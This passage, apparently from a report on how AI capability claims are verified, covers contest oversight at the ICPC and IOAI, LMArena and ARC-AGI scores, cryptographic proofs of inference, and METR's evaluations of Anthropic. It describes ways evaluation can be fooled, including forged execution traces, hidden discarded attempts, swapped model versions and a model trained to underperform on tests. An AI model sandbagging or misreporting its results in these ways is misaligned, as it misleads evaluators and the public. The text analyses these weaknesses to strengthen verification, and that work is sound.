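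OpenAI's account covers some of the stages at which people can help. OpenAI received the same PDF, which suggests that nobody rewrote the problems, at least before they reached the company. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and that the experimental model selected which ones to submit. That rules out a human choice among the answers. Another OpenAI researcher later told Willison that the models could run and test their code but had no internet access. The quoted statements don't mention corrections or restarts. All of this information comes from OpenAI, and the ICPC would have known only about the PDF firsthand.

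The judge's log is a better source because the contest keeps it. OpenAI reported that its first submission was correct on eleven problems and that the hardest took nine attempts. A Codeforces commenter put Google's total at 17 submissions for its ten solved problems, which means seven rejections. Ateneo de Manila University's *Contest Rules* for a regional contest set out the usual ICPC scoring, in which each rejected attempt on a solved problem adds 20 minutes to a team's time. On that basis, 140 of the 677 minutes Google reported would be penalties.

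The judge's submission log can confirm when each program arrived and whether it passed, but not what happened between attempts. If an engineer had looked at a rejected program and suggested another approach, the log would show only one more submission. Nothing suggests that anybody did this during OpenAI's nine attempts, but a record of the time between them would be more informative than another look at the final program.

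The ICPC's confirmation of Google's entry was narrow. Bill Poucher, the ICPC's executive director, congratulated the company and referred to "gold-level results". Google says in its closing note that the ICPC confirmed the solutions as "complete and accepted", but that its review did not cover Google's "system, processes, or underlying model". Google had attached almost the same note to its mathematics result two months earlier.

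Both companies are among the ICPC's long-term sponsors, according to the Dubai Media Office. The next World Finals are due to be held in Dubai in April 2027, so the organisers have time to publish what "oversight" will involve if AI systems enter again.

### The IOAI's written rules

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) gives high-school students machine learning problems. For its August 2026 contest in Astana, Kazakhstan, it created a separate AI Models Track and wrote rules for what the people running the models could do.

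Under the IOAI rules, people may only start the run, watch the model's output, and restart services if an API (the connection through which software calls a model) fails. While the submission window is open, they may not solve problems for the model or correct, debug, edit or improve its answers. The model must submit its own answers, using credentials from the organisers.

The organisers' question-and-answer page, IOAI's *AI Model Track*, is stricter. The IOAI supplies the short prompt that starts the run. If the system stops by itself, the operator may enter only a "continuation" prompt, which the IOAI also supplies. Entrants can still write general instructions for their systems beforehand if they disclose them.

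These rules cover every stage at which people can help, including restarts. Their weak point is enforcement, because entrants run their systems on their own hardware and don't have to travel to Astana. An operator who can watch the output and is allowed to restart a failed service could, in principle, restart one that had not failed.

On each of the two contest days, the models have six hours to solve three problems, with up to 50 submissions per problem. They submit code to Kaggle, an online platform for machine-learning contests, which runs every entry in the same environment. The organisers learn about the other conditions in several ways.

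| Point at issue | How the IOAI finds out | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the submitted solution | Kaggle runs the code on standard hardware | Tested |
| Time and number of submissions | Kaggle receives them | Watched |
| Internet access, tools, multiple agents, human-written prompts | The entrant declares them | Told |
| Running time, tokens and dollar cost | The entrant publishes them | Told |
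| No human corrections | The entrant accepts the rule, and may submit records for the jury to read | Told, with records for some entries |
| Whether the result can be repeated | The jury can rerun a model that is open to the public | Tested, if the jury does so |

The IOAI calls these records execution traces. According to the question-and-answer page, an entrant sees its percentile scores within 24 hours of a session and then has 48 hours to decide whether to have them verified. If it chooses verification, it confidentially gives the jury timestamped inputs and outputs for the model, its tools and any subagents, along with any human-written system prompts.

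A trace is still the company's own document, and a determined cheat could edit it, but the jury can compare it with Kaggle's records. Each submitted program should appear in the trace as something the model wrote, at a time consistent with when Kaggle received it. If an engineer typed in a fix, that code would have no source in the trace, so the company would risk being caught unless someone also forged that part of the trace, which would be laborious. The comparison requires a lot of reading, and the rules allow at most a week for the jury's review, although the question-and-answer page allows four weeks from when the entrant submits its traces.

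Rerunning a public model avoids that dependence on the company's records. If the jury got a similar score, that would show the system didn't need help, though it could still have received some the first time. The rules therefore limit awards to open-weight and publicly accessible models whose results the jury can independently reproduce. An internal model gets a percentile rank for reference, but no award. The question-and-answer page, however, describes any verified score under an organisation's name as eligible for a medal. The IOAI presents the rules document as the official version, so its restriction presumably applies.

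An entrant that dislikes its score can't withdraw after competing, but it can appear under a pseudonym. This is better than letting bad results disappear from the ranking, but the companies named on the leaderboard are those that saw their scores first and were content to be named. Readers therefore can't use the list to work out how often a particular company does badly.

The financial terms are public, unlike the IOI's in 2025. Each organisation may enter up to three models, at most one of them internal. The first is free, sponsors get a second free, and each additional model costs €25,000. The fee covers entry and two observer places in Astana. The rules give sponsors no advantage in scoring.

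Each entrant may also nominate one representative to the track's jury, subject to approval by the existing jury and the IOAI's board. These jurors can ask questions, hear results and propose decisions, but only the scientific committee and the board can make binding ones. For companies with more than 500 employees, each business unit under its own vice-president counts as a separate organisation, so a company with four such units could enter twelve models and nominate four jurors. Only the jurors assigned to verification see the traces, but the rules don't expressly bar an entrant's nominee from that work. A juror employed by an entrant could hardly count as independent under the ISO/IEC definition of a third party when judging that company's model or a rival's.

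A gold in this track shows that a system did well among the AI entries, not that it matched the students who won gold. The IOAI measures each model's score against the best AI score on the same task and ranks the models by percentile. The organisers plan to publish no scores for individual models beyond the percentile, and they reserve any comparison with humans for themselves, "in bounded form".

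The rules end by stating that participation, ranking or publication is not "certification, endorsement or approval" of a model, and that nobody should rely on it as evidence that the model suits a particular purpose. They describe the award as a certificate at a level equivalent to gold, silver or bronze. On its question-and-answer page, however, the IOAI promises the best systems "official IOAI Gold, Silver, and Bronze medals" and invites companies to "showcase" their models.

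## Checking which system ran and how much computing it used

A leaderboard usually lists a product name, such as "o3" or "Llama 4 Maverick", but a score belongs to a *system version*, meaning the exact model, settings and surrounding software used. Changing any of these can move a score by tens of percentage points. An outsider can get the score right without knowing exactly which version produced it.

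### Llama 4 on LMArena

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download. The launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, credited Maverick with a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and, in the same sentence, cited "an experimental chat version" that had scored 1417 on LMArena. LMArena is a website that rates models using votes from visitors, who enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one.

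The experimental version was a different model from the one people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was a customised model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The downloadable version later scored below several older rivals on the site, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, adding the downloadable version to the site and changing its leaderboard policies. The comparisons helped explain the votes by showing readers what the voters had seen. The experimental model's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

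The rating was accurate for the model LMArena had tested, which Meta had called experimental, but Meta used that rating to support a claim about a different version. If a model's weights are public, a tester can prevent this by downloading and running them. A tester can usually identify a model that stays on the company's servers only by the name the company gives it.

### Many attempts at one problem

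Even when everyone agrees on which model ran, a score means little without the number of attempts. Suppose a system solves a problem on 5 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 64 of them all fail is 0.95⁶⁴, or just under 4 per cent, so a system given 64 attempts finds at least one correct answer about 96 per cent of the time.

But the system still has to pick out a correct answer. If it picks one of the 64 at random, it will be right only 5 per cent of the time. Suppose it has a checker that passes every correct answer and one in twenty wrong ones. On average, about three of the 64 answers are correct, and about three of the 61 wrong ones also pass. A random pick from the answers that pass will be right about 51 per cent of the time, or about 82 per cent if the checker passes only one wrong answer in a hundred. Repeated attempts are therefore most valuable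 where checking is quick and reliable, as it is for proofs in Lean.

The 5 per cent might also be an average over many problems. If a system always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the other nineteen, it solves no more of them in 64 attempts than in one.

The olympiad experiment by Huang and Yang shows how much a scaffold can add. With their scaffold, each of the three models solved five of the six problems from 2025. Without it, the accuracies were 31.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21.4 for Grok 4 and 38.1 for GPT-5. (They give the scaffold's accuracy as about 85.7 per cent, which isn't five sixths but would fit 36 of the contest's 42 points.)

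The lower scores, without the scaffold, already came from selecting the best of 32 candidate solutions. The claim "GPT-5 solved five olympiad problems" therefore leaves out the scaffold, which more than doubled the model's score.

### OpenAI's o3, before and after release

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, publishes reasoning tests called ARC-AGI. In the first version, ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 the foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 puzzles that it keeps off the public internet. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two scores, because OpenAI asked for tests at two levels of compute.

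o3 scored 75.7 per cent with six samples per puzzle and 87.5 per cent with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times the compute and removed about half the errors. Both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per sample, so nearly all the extra computing went into more samples rather than longer thinking in each.

ARC Prize called the result a "genuine breakthrough", with good reason, since GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent earlier that year. It also published the sample counts and token totals, and disclosed that OpenAI had trained this version on 75 per cent of the benchmark's public training set. OpenAI had shared no other details of that training, so ARC Prize could not tell how much it had helped.

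OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was a different model from the preview. The released version was tuned for chat and had less compute available for each answer, and OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI data. ARC Prize retested it and reported much lower scores than the preview's in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

| Version of o3 | Setting | Score on the 100 hidden puzzles |
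|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| Released model, April 2025 | Medium reasoning | 53% |
| Released model, April 2025 | Low reasoning | 41% |
| Released model, April 2025 | High reasoning | Not ranked |

At the high setting, the released model returned answers to 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82 per cent of those right, but ARC Prize warned against using the figure, because the answers that came back first were more often correct. If the missing answers counted as wrong, the run would score about 30 per cent.

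A customer who bought access to o3 in April because of the December score got a different system from the one tested in December. The score was still real, and it showed what an AI system could do at the time if somebody paid for enough computing.

### Where the benchmark stands now

The o3 scores are now out of date. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 and 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The third test consists of unfamiliar games with no instructions, which the model has to explore move by move. As recently as July 2026, OpenAI's best score on it was 7.8 per cent, from GPT-5.6 Sol.

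OpenAI thought that score was too low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, and looked into the scaffold, or "harness", that the foundation was using. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised earlier play instead of dropping it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

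According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation replied that its official scores use a standard approach without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI's settings are closer to what its customers use, while a common scaffold is better for comparing companies. But a common scaffold isn't neutral if some models were trained to rely on features it lacks.

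In September the foundation began to report both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra 62.7 per cent with the standard scaffold and 99.9 per cent with the "provider adapter", which keeps the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. The run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that 62.7 per cent is therefore the fair figure to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, and that is still a very large improvement.

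Later figures, reported by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, show that the scaffold can also decide which company comes first.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (presumably) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The uncertain entry comes from ARC Prize's own results page, which lists 97.72 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the scaffold. The page also gives no label for the 100 per cent scored by OpenAI's Astra, even though the foundation had promised in September to label each condition clearly. A reader who sees only that page would rank Astra first, although Fable leads by about 11 points when both use the standard scaffold.

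Outside developers can also build scaffolds. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its AVO agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from a 30 per cent baseline to 100 per cent. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 100 per cent is for the public games, which developers can study in advance, while the baseline matches the foundation's score for Opus 5 on hidden games. The gap is still too large to ignore, and NVIDIA fairly credits the result to the complete system.

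ARC-AGI-3 now has little room left to separate the best systems, at least when they use features built by their own developers. Faisal says the foundation hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027.

### What a "verified" score covers

The foundation launched the ARC Prize Verified programme in November 2025 because companies were announcing scores obtained with different data and prompts. Under ARC Prize's current policy, foundation staff run the test themselves on hidden tasks, using open-source testing software. They record the model's name, reasoning level and token limit in a public file. They base the score on a single run and calculate the cost from retail prices. For ARC-AGI-3, they also publish replays of the model's moves.

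Besides which answers were correct, the foundation knows which settings it requested, which scaffold it used and how many times it ran the test. It does not turn on extra tools such as code execution or web search unless the public file lists them.

The foundation knows less about what happens on the company's servers. When it sends a request to "GPT-6 Astra", it relies on OpenAI to run the model that customers get under that name. The single-run rule limits how often the foundation asks, but a provider's system could in principle make several attempts at one request and return only the best. An unusually long delay might reveal this, as might an unusually large token count if the company reports all the tokens.

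Testing through a company's servers also means sending the company the hidden tasks. ARC Prize requires providers to agree not to keep the data, but it acknowledges that some may leak over time, so it calls these tasks "semi-private". It watches the gap between scores on public and hidden tasks for signs of trouble, and plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

The policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, but every GPT-6 Astra run that the foundation published for ARC-AGI-3 cost more, from about $17,000 to nearly $50,000. The foundation disclosed those costs, but a reader who relied only on the policy would assume a limit on compute that the foundation had not applied.

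AI companies are among the foundation's donors, and five of them sponsored the development of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize says donations don't affect testing or verification. An academic panel reviews its methods, but not each score.

### Reruns, logs and bills

If a company releases its model and scaffold, anyone who can afford the computing can rerun them and see whether they get a similar score. The IOAI gives awards only for results that its jury can reproduce this way. A successful rerun shows that the released system can produce the result, but not that the company used the same number of attempts the first time. A provider may also later change the model offered under a given name. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the o3 preview, because OpenAI never released it.

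Logs can show some of what a rerun misses. The foundation's replays let a reader follow Astra through a game and see whether it explored sensibly or got lucky. They don't include its private reasoning, which passes between requests in a form the foundation can't read. A company's log of its own run may also omit discarded attempts, and the attestor would need another record to detect the omission.

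The reported cost of a run is less objective than it looks because it can depend on an assumed price. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that the smaller o3 run on 400 public puzzles had cost $6,677, while the cost of the larger run was undisclosed. The foundation's table now gives $66,772 for the same smaller run. The o3 preview never had a public price, so the foundation based its price on similar OpenAI models and changed it twice, ending with $80 per million tokens. At that price, the run's 111 million tokens would cost about $8,900, so the foundation apparently missed this row in its last update.

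The choice of price could have decided whether o3 qualified for the leaderboard, which had a $10,000 limit. The run that scored 75.7 per cent on the hidden puzzles cost $2,680 at $80 per million tokens, but would have cost about $20,000 at the price implied by the $66,772 figure, about $600 per million. The computing was the same in both cases, so an attestor should report tokens and samples alongside any price. Token counts don't fully measure computing either, since a large model does more computing per token than a small one.

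The name of a setting is an even worse guide to how much computing a run used. With the standard scaffold, Astra cost $48,090 to run at "medium" reasoning effort and scored 38.6 per cent. At "max" it cost $26,098 and scored 62.7 per cent, presumably because a model that understands a game quickly needs fewer moves to finish it.

These figures all concern the compute used to answer questions. Outsiders know even less about the compute used to train a model, which they have to estimate from clues such as a company's hardware and spending. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the training compute for Claude models had typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic is in a much better position to know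 than outside estimators, but readers still have to rely on the company's word. They can't check the figure by testing Claude, because a model's answers don't reveal how much computing went into its training.

Attestors can check more, at least about the compute used to answer, when they run a program on hardware they control, because they know which program ran and can cap how long it runs. In the foundation's own contest, teams submit code through Kaggle, and the winning solutions are open source and able to run offline. Faisal reports that the best of them scored 91.25 per cent on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks in 2026. The largest companies are unlikely to hand over their models to be run this way.

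### Cryptographic proof of which model answered

Cryptography could let an attestor check which model answered without having the model. The company first publishes a commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the model's weights. If the company later swaps in different weights, the mismatch will be detectable. For each answer, the company produces a mathematical proof that the committed weights give that answer to a particular prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the attestor can check it without learning anything about the weights.

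The main obstacle is speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) puts the extra time for existing methods at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. If each sample took 300 seconds to prove, a single machine would need almost a year to prove the 102,400 samples in the larger o3 run. The actual time would probably be much longer, because each sample was about 56,000 tokens long and the leading models are much bigger than the ones researchers have tested. A company could spread the work over many machines or prove only a random selection of answers that the attestor chooses after the run.

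Some researchers accept weaker guarantees in exchange for a faster check. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes protocols for services that already hide users' prompts from the company running the model. The protocols reuse that protection to check the model's computation. One of them is about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on a single step of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. The protocols resist many kinds of attack, but their guarantees are weaker than a zero-knowledge proof's.

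Even a fast and perfect proof would show only that the committed weights produced an answer. Somebody would still have to establish that those weights are the ones in the announced product, for instance by requiring proofs against the same commitment when ordinary customers use it. This would have exposed the Llama 4 mismatch at once. The proof would also cover only the answers the company chose to submit, and it would be just as valid if the model had made 1,000 other attempts or an engineer had put a hint in the prompt. An attestor who could read the prompt would see the hint but still could not count the discarded attempts.

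## What independent evaluators and auditors confirm

A cryptographic proof could show which model gave an answer, but some claims aren't about answers. To check a company's claim that its research is speeding up at a certain rate, or that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, an outsider has to look at the company's records and reasoning as well as its models. "Independent evaluation" of such claims covers at least three jobs, and each supports a different kind of statement.

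| Job | Access it needs | Statement it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The model, its settings and enough time to run tasks | "This version scored 60 per cent on these tasks under these conditions" |
| Reviewing a developer's argument | The written argument and the evidence behind it | "This evidence does (or does not) support the conclusion" |
| Auditing an organisation | Records, staff, internal systems and a standard to judge by | "The company followed this policy during this period" |

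A good test score doesn't show that a company follows its safety policy, and an auditor's finding that the company follows it doesn't show that the policy is strict enough.

### What testers take on trust

An evaluator's report on a new model can depend more on the developer's information than on the evaluator's own tests. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. The main evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had access to the model for ten business days, with its reasoning visible, and ran a few tasks of its own, including one that tested open-ended research.

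METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR disclosed these terms at the top. But someone who hears only that "METR evaluated Mythos 5.1" would probably assume METR ran the 212 benchmarks.

Even an evaluator's own tests depend on facts it can't observe. A model might score badly because its developer trained it to fail that kind of task or handed over a weaker version. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it gave the company a new "assurance checklist" and listed in its report the assurances it received. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements were not misleading.

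The checklist answers are still OpenAI's own claims, so METR's conclusions about GPT-5 held only if those answers were true. Written answers are useful because a specific false statement is easier to expose than silence. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that METR had redacted some of the checklist's details and specific wording, but that none of the redactions in the GPT-5 report affected the report's conclusions or tone.

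Government testers also limit what they claim. The UK's AI Security Institute, launched in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, said at its launch that it was not a regulator and that its evaluations would not designate any system as safe. In late 2024, it and its US counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and they called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. The US body, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the standards agency NIST, which routinely states in its publications that naming a commercial product does not imply endorsement. A developer can truthfully say that both governments tested its model, but the institutes' statements don't support a claim that they found it safe.

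### FrontierMath and the meaning of independence

An AI developer's access to a test can threaten the evaluator's independence more than payment, which is the most familiar threat. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems, involved both. OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 core problems, and had access to them and most of their solutions.

Epoch AI launched the benchmark in November 2024 but did not disclose OpenAI's support until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25 per cent. Earlier models had scored about 2 per cent. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch AI later said that its contract had restricted what it could disclose, and that it should have been more open with the mathematicians. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

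Seeing a test's problems can help a company raise its model's score, though funding the test does not. The company could train on the problems or, more innocently, use them to choose between training methods. Nothing public shows that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath, but readers had only a verbal agreement that it wouldn't, and for the first six weeks they did not know that OpenAI had access to the problems.

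In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released o3 itself and got about 10 per cent. It suggested ordinary reasons for the gap: OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more compute, and the two tests had used different sets of problems. The released o3 was also not the model that OpenAI had tested in December. So the lower score does not make the December one false. But OpenAI had run the December test, and a reader who saw Epoch AI's benchmark in the announcement could easily have taken the score for Epoch AI's finding. (Both scores are now history, since later models have gone far beyond them.)

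Epoch AI has since withheld some of the material from OpenAI, including the solutions to about 50 of the original problems. In the hardest tier, which Epoch AI added in 2025, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. A model that did much better on the 28 than on the 20 would arouse suspicion.

The comparison can detect only large gaps, though. If a model solved about half of each group, the gap would have to reach about 29 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level. Epoch AI could therefore catch a model that had memorised the problems wholesale, but probably not one whose score had risen by a few points from seeing them. Epoch AI also promised to tell contributors from the start who was funding the work and who would have access to it.

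### Right conclusion, weak argument

A reviewer has to decide whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion, and can find that it doesn't even if the conclusion is true. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this".

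Part of Anthropic's case was an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like this. Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR also thought Anthropic's argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it.

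METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk is very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of what had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Reporting only that METR agrees would be accurate but would leave out most of what it found.

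METR also wrote a second version of the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, and recommended that readers use the original. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

METR reached a similar conclusion about the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

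This time the disagreement was partly about how to describe a speed-up factor very close to two. In its public report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that the comparison was with how fast the work would go without AI.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had also read a private version of the report, which was less definite than the public one. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

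Both phrases accurately describe 1.97, so a reviewer with only the public report could not have found fault with the sentence. METR could, because it had access to the underlying estimate for comparison. Anthropic had allowed a similar comparison a year earlier, when it gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

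### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger project, which it published on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In that project, METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's own list of the data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes metrics from different stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding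 up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

METR saw much more than outsiders usually do, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR did its own calculations, mostly on data that Anthropic supplied. The project is also hard to place among the three jobs, because METR had something close to an auditor's access but used it to make its own estimate, not to check whether Anthropic met a standard.

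METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Such tasks have goals clear enough for a computer to grade the results. The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Acceleration | Range given |
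|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
| AECI growth since October 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| AECI growth under other choices of analysis | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Growth with models from all developers included | 1.4 times | |

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the estimate of 1.9 covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. When METR varied the analysis, the lower end fell to 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration. Quoting the estimate and its interval without the range across analyses makes the result sound more certain than it is.

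METR gave two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would make the recent growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Access to unreleased models made a clear difference to the main estimate. Mowshowitz notes that a single jump in capability, with no lasting change in the rate of progress, could explain the scores of public models alone. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, and only a company or someone it gives access to can supply them.

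METR's answer to the second question is less certain. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but dividing the credit among the other causes is harder. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also reports some disagreement among METR's staff.

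The assessment soon became relevant to a formal commitment in Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". The threshold applies when the company observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the project, thought based on METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

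On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. METR's assessment is good evidence about whether Anthropic had met the threshold, but not confirmation that the company had, because METR estimated progress on well-specified tasks and the threshold concerns overall capabilities.

METR worked on its usual unpaid terms and mostly used the free tokens from Anthropic to analyse the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR disclosed all of this.

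Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so the assessment provides no evidence about that division either way.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text. METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended much on the removed information. METR wrote that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

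METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It had seen but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The AECI analysis remained public, so readers can check some of the reasoning behind "about twice as fast", but they must rely much more on METR's word for its finding that no bottleneck was about to stop the acceleration.

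Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Removing it serves Anthropic's commercial interest, but there is also a safety argument. If AI research is already speeding up dangerously, publishing what works best would help every other company speed up too.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. In October 2026 it began to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

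If developers had to publish everything they showed an evaluator, they would probably show much less. METR might then have had only public benchmark scores, and its report would have been fully transparent but based on weaker evidence.

METR said that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite unsure how to combine it. Other experts most need to see this kind of evidence, because they might reasonably interpret it differently. If METR had only confirmed a simple fact, such as the number of employees, its word would have been a better substitute for the records.

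In September, before METR published the assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Published evidence also lets outsiders judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one, and a company could get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

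Cotra accepts that perfect transparency isn't possible. METR's report on an earlier incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face included an appendix on methods, but not the prompts or code that METR had used. Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as its authors could. Readers of the redacted Anthropic assessment can't do that, and Cotra herself had not seen the unredacted version.

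Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. It may well do so, but evidence that outsiders can't see doesn't make the case stronger or weaker for them. METR's overall estimate of about 2 is very close to the 1.9 that it could publish, so the redacted evidence seems to have affected METR's confidence and explanation more than the number.

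METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticised the redactions anyway, which is some evidence of independence. Still, an evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its work has a reason to be tactful, even if it never takes a fee.

More people could see the confidential material without all of it being published. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public could get a redacted report while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators get the full one. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but would have liked fewer redactions, and he supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company. A second evaluator could also study the same confidential evidence and make its own estimate before seeing METR's. Readers still couldn't see the evidence, but they would learn whether two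 competent groups had drawn the same conclusion from it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

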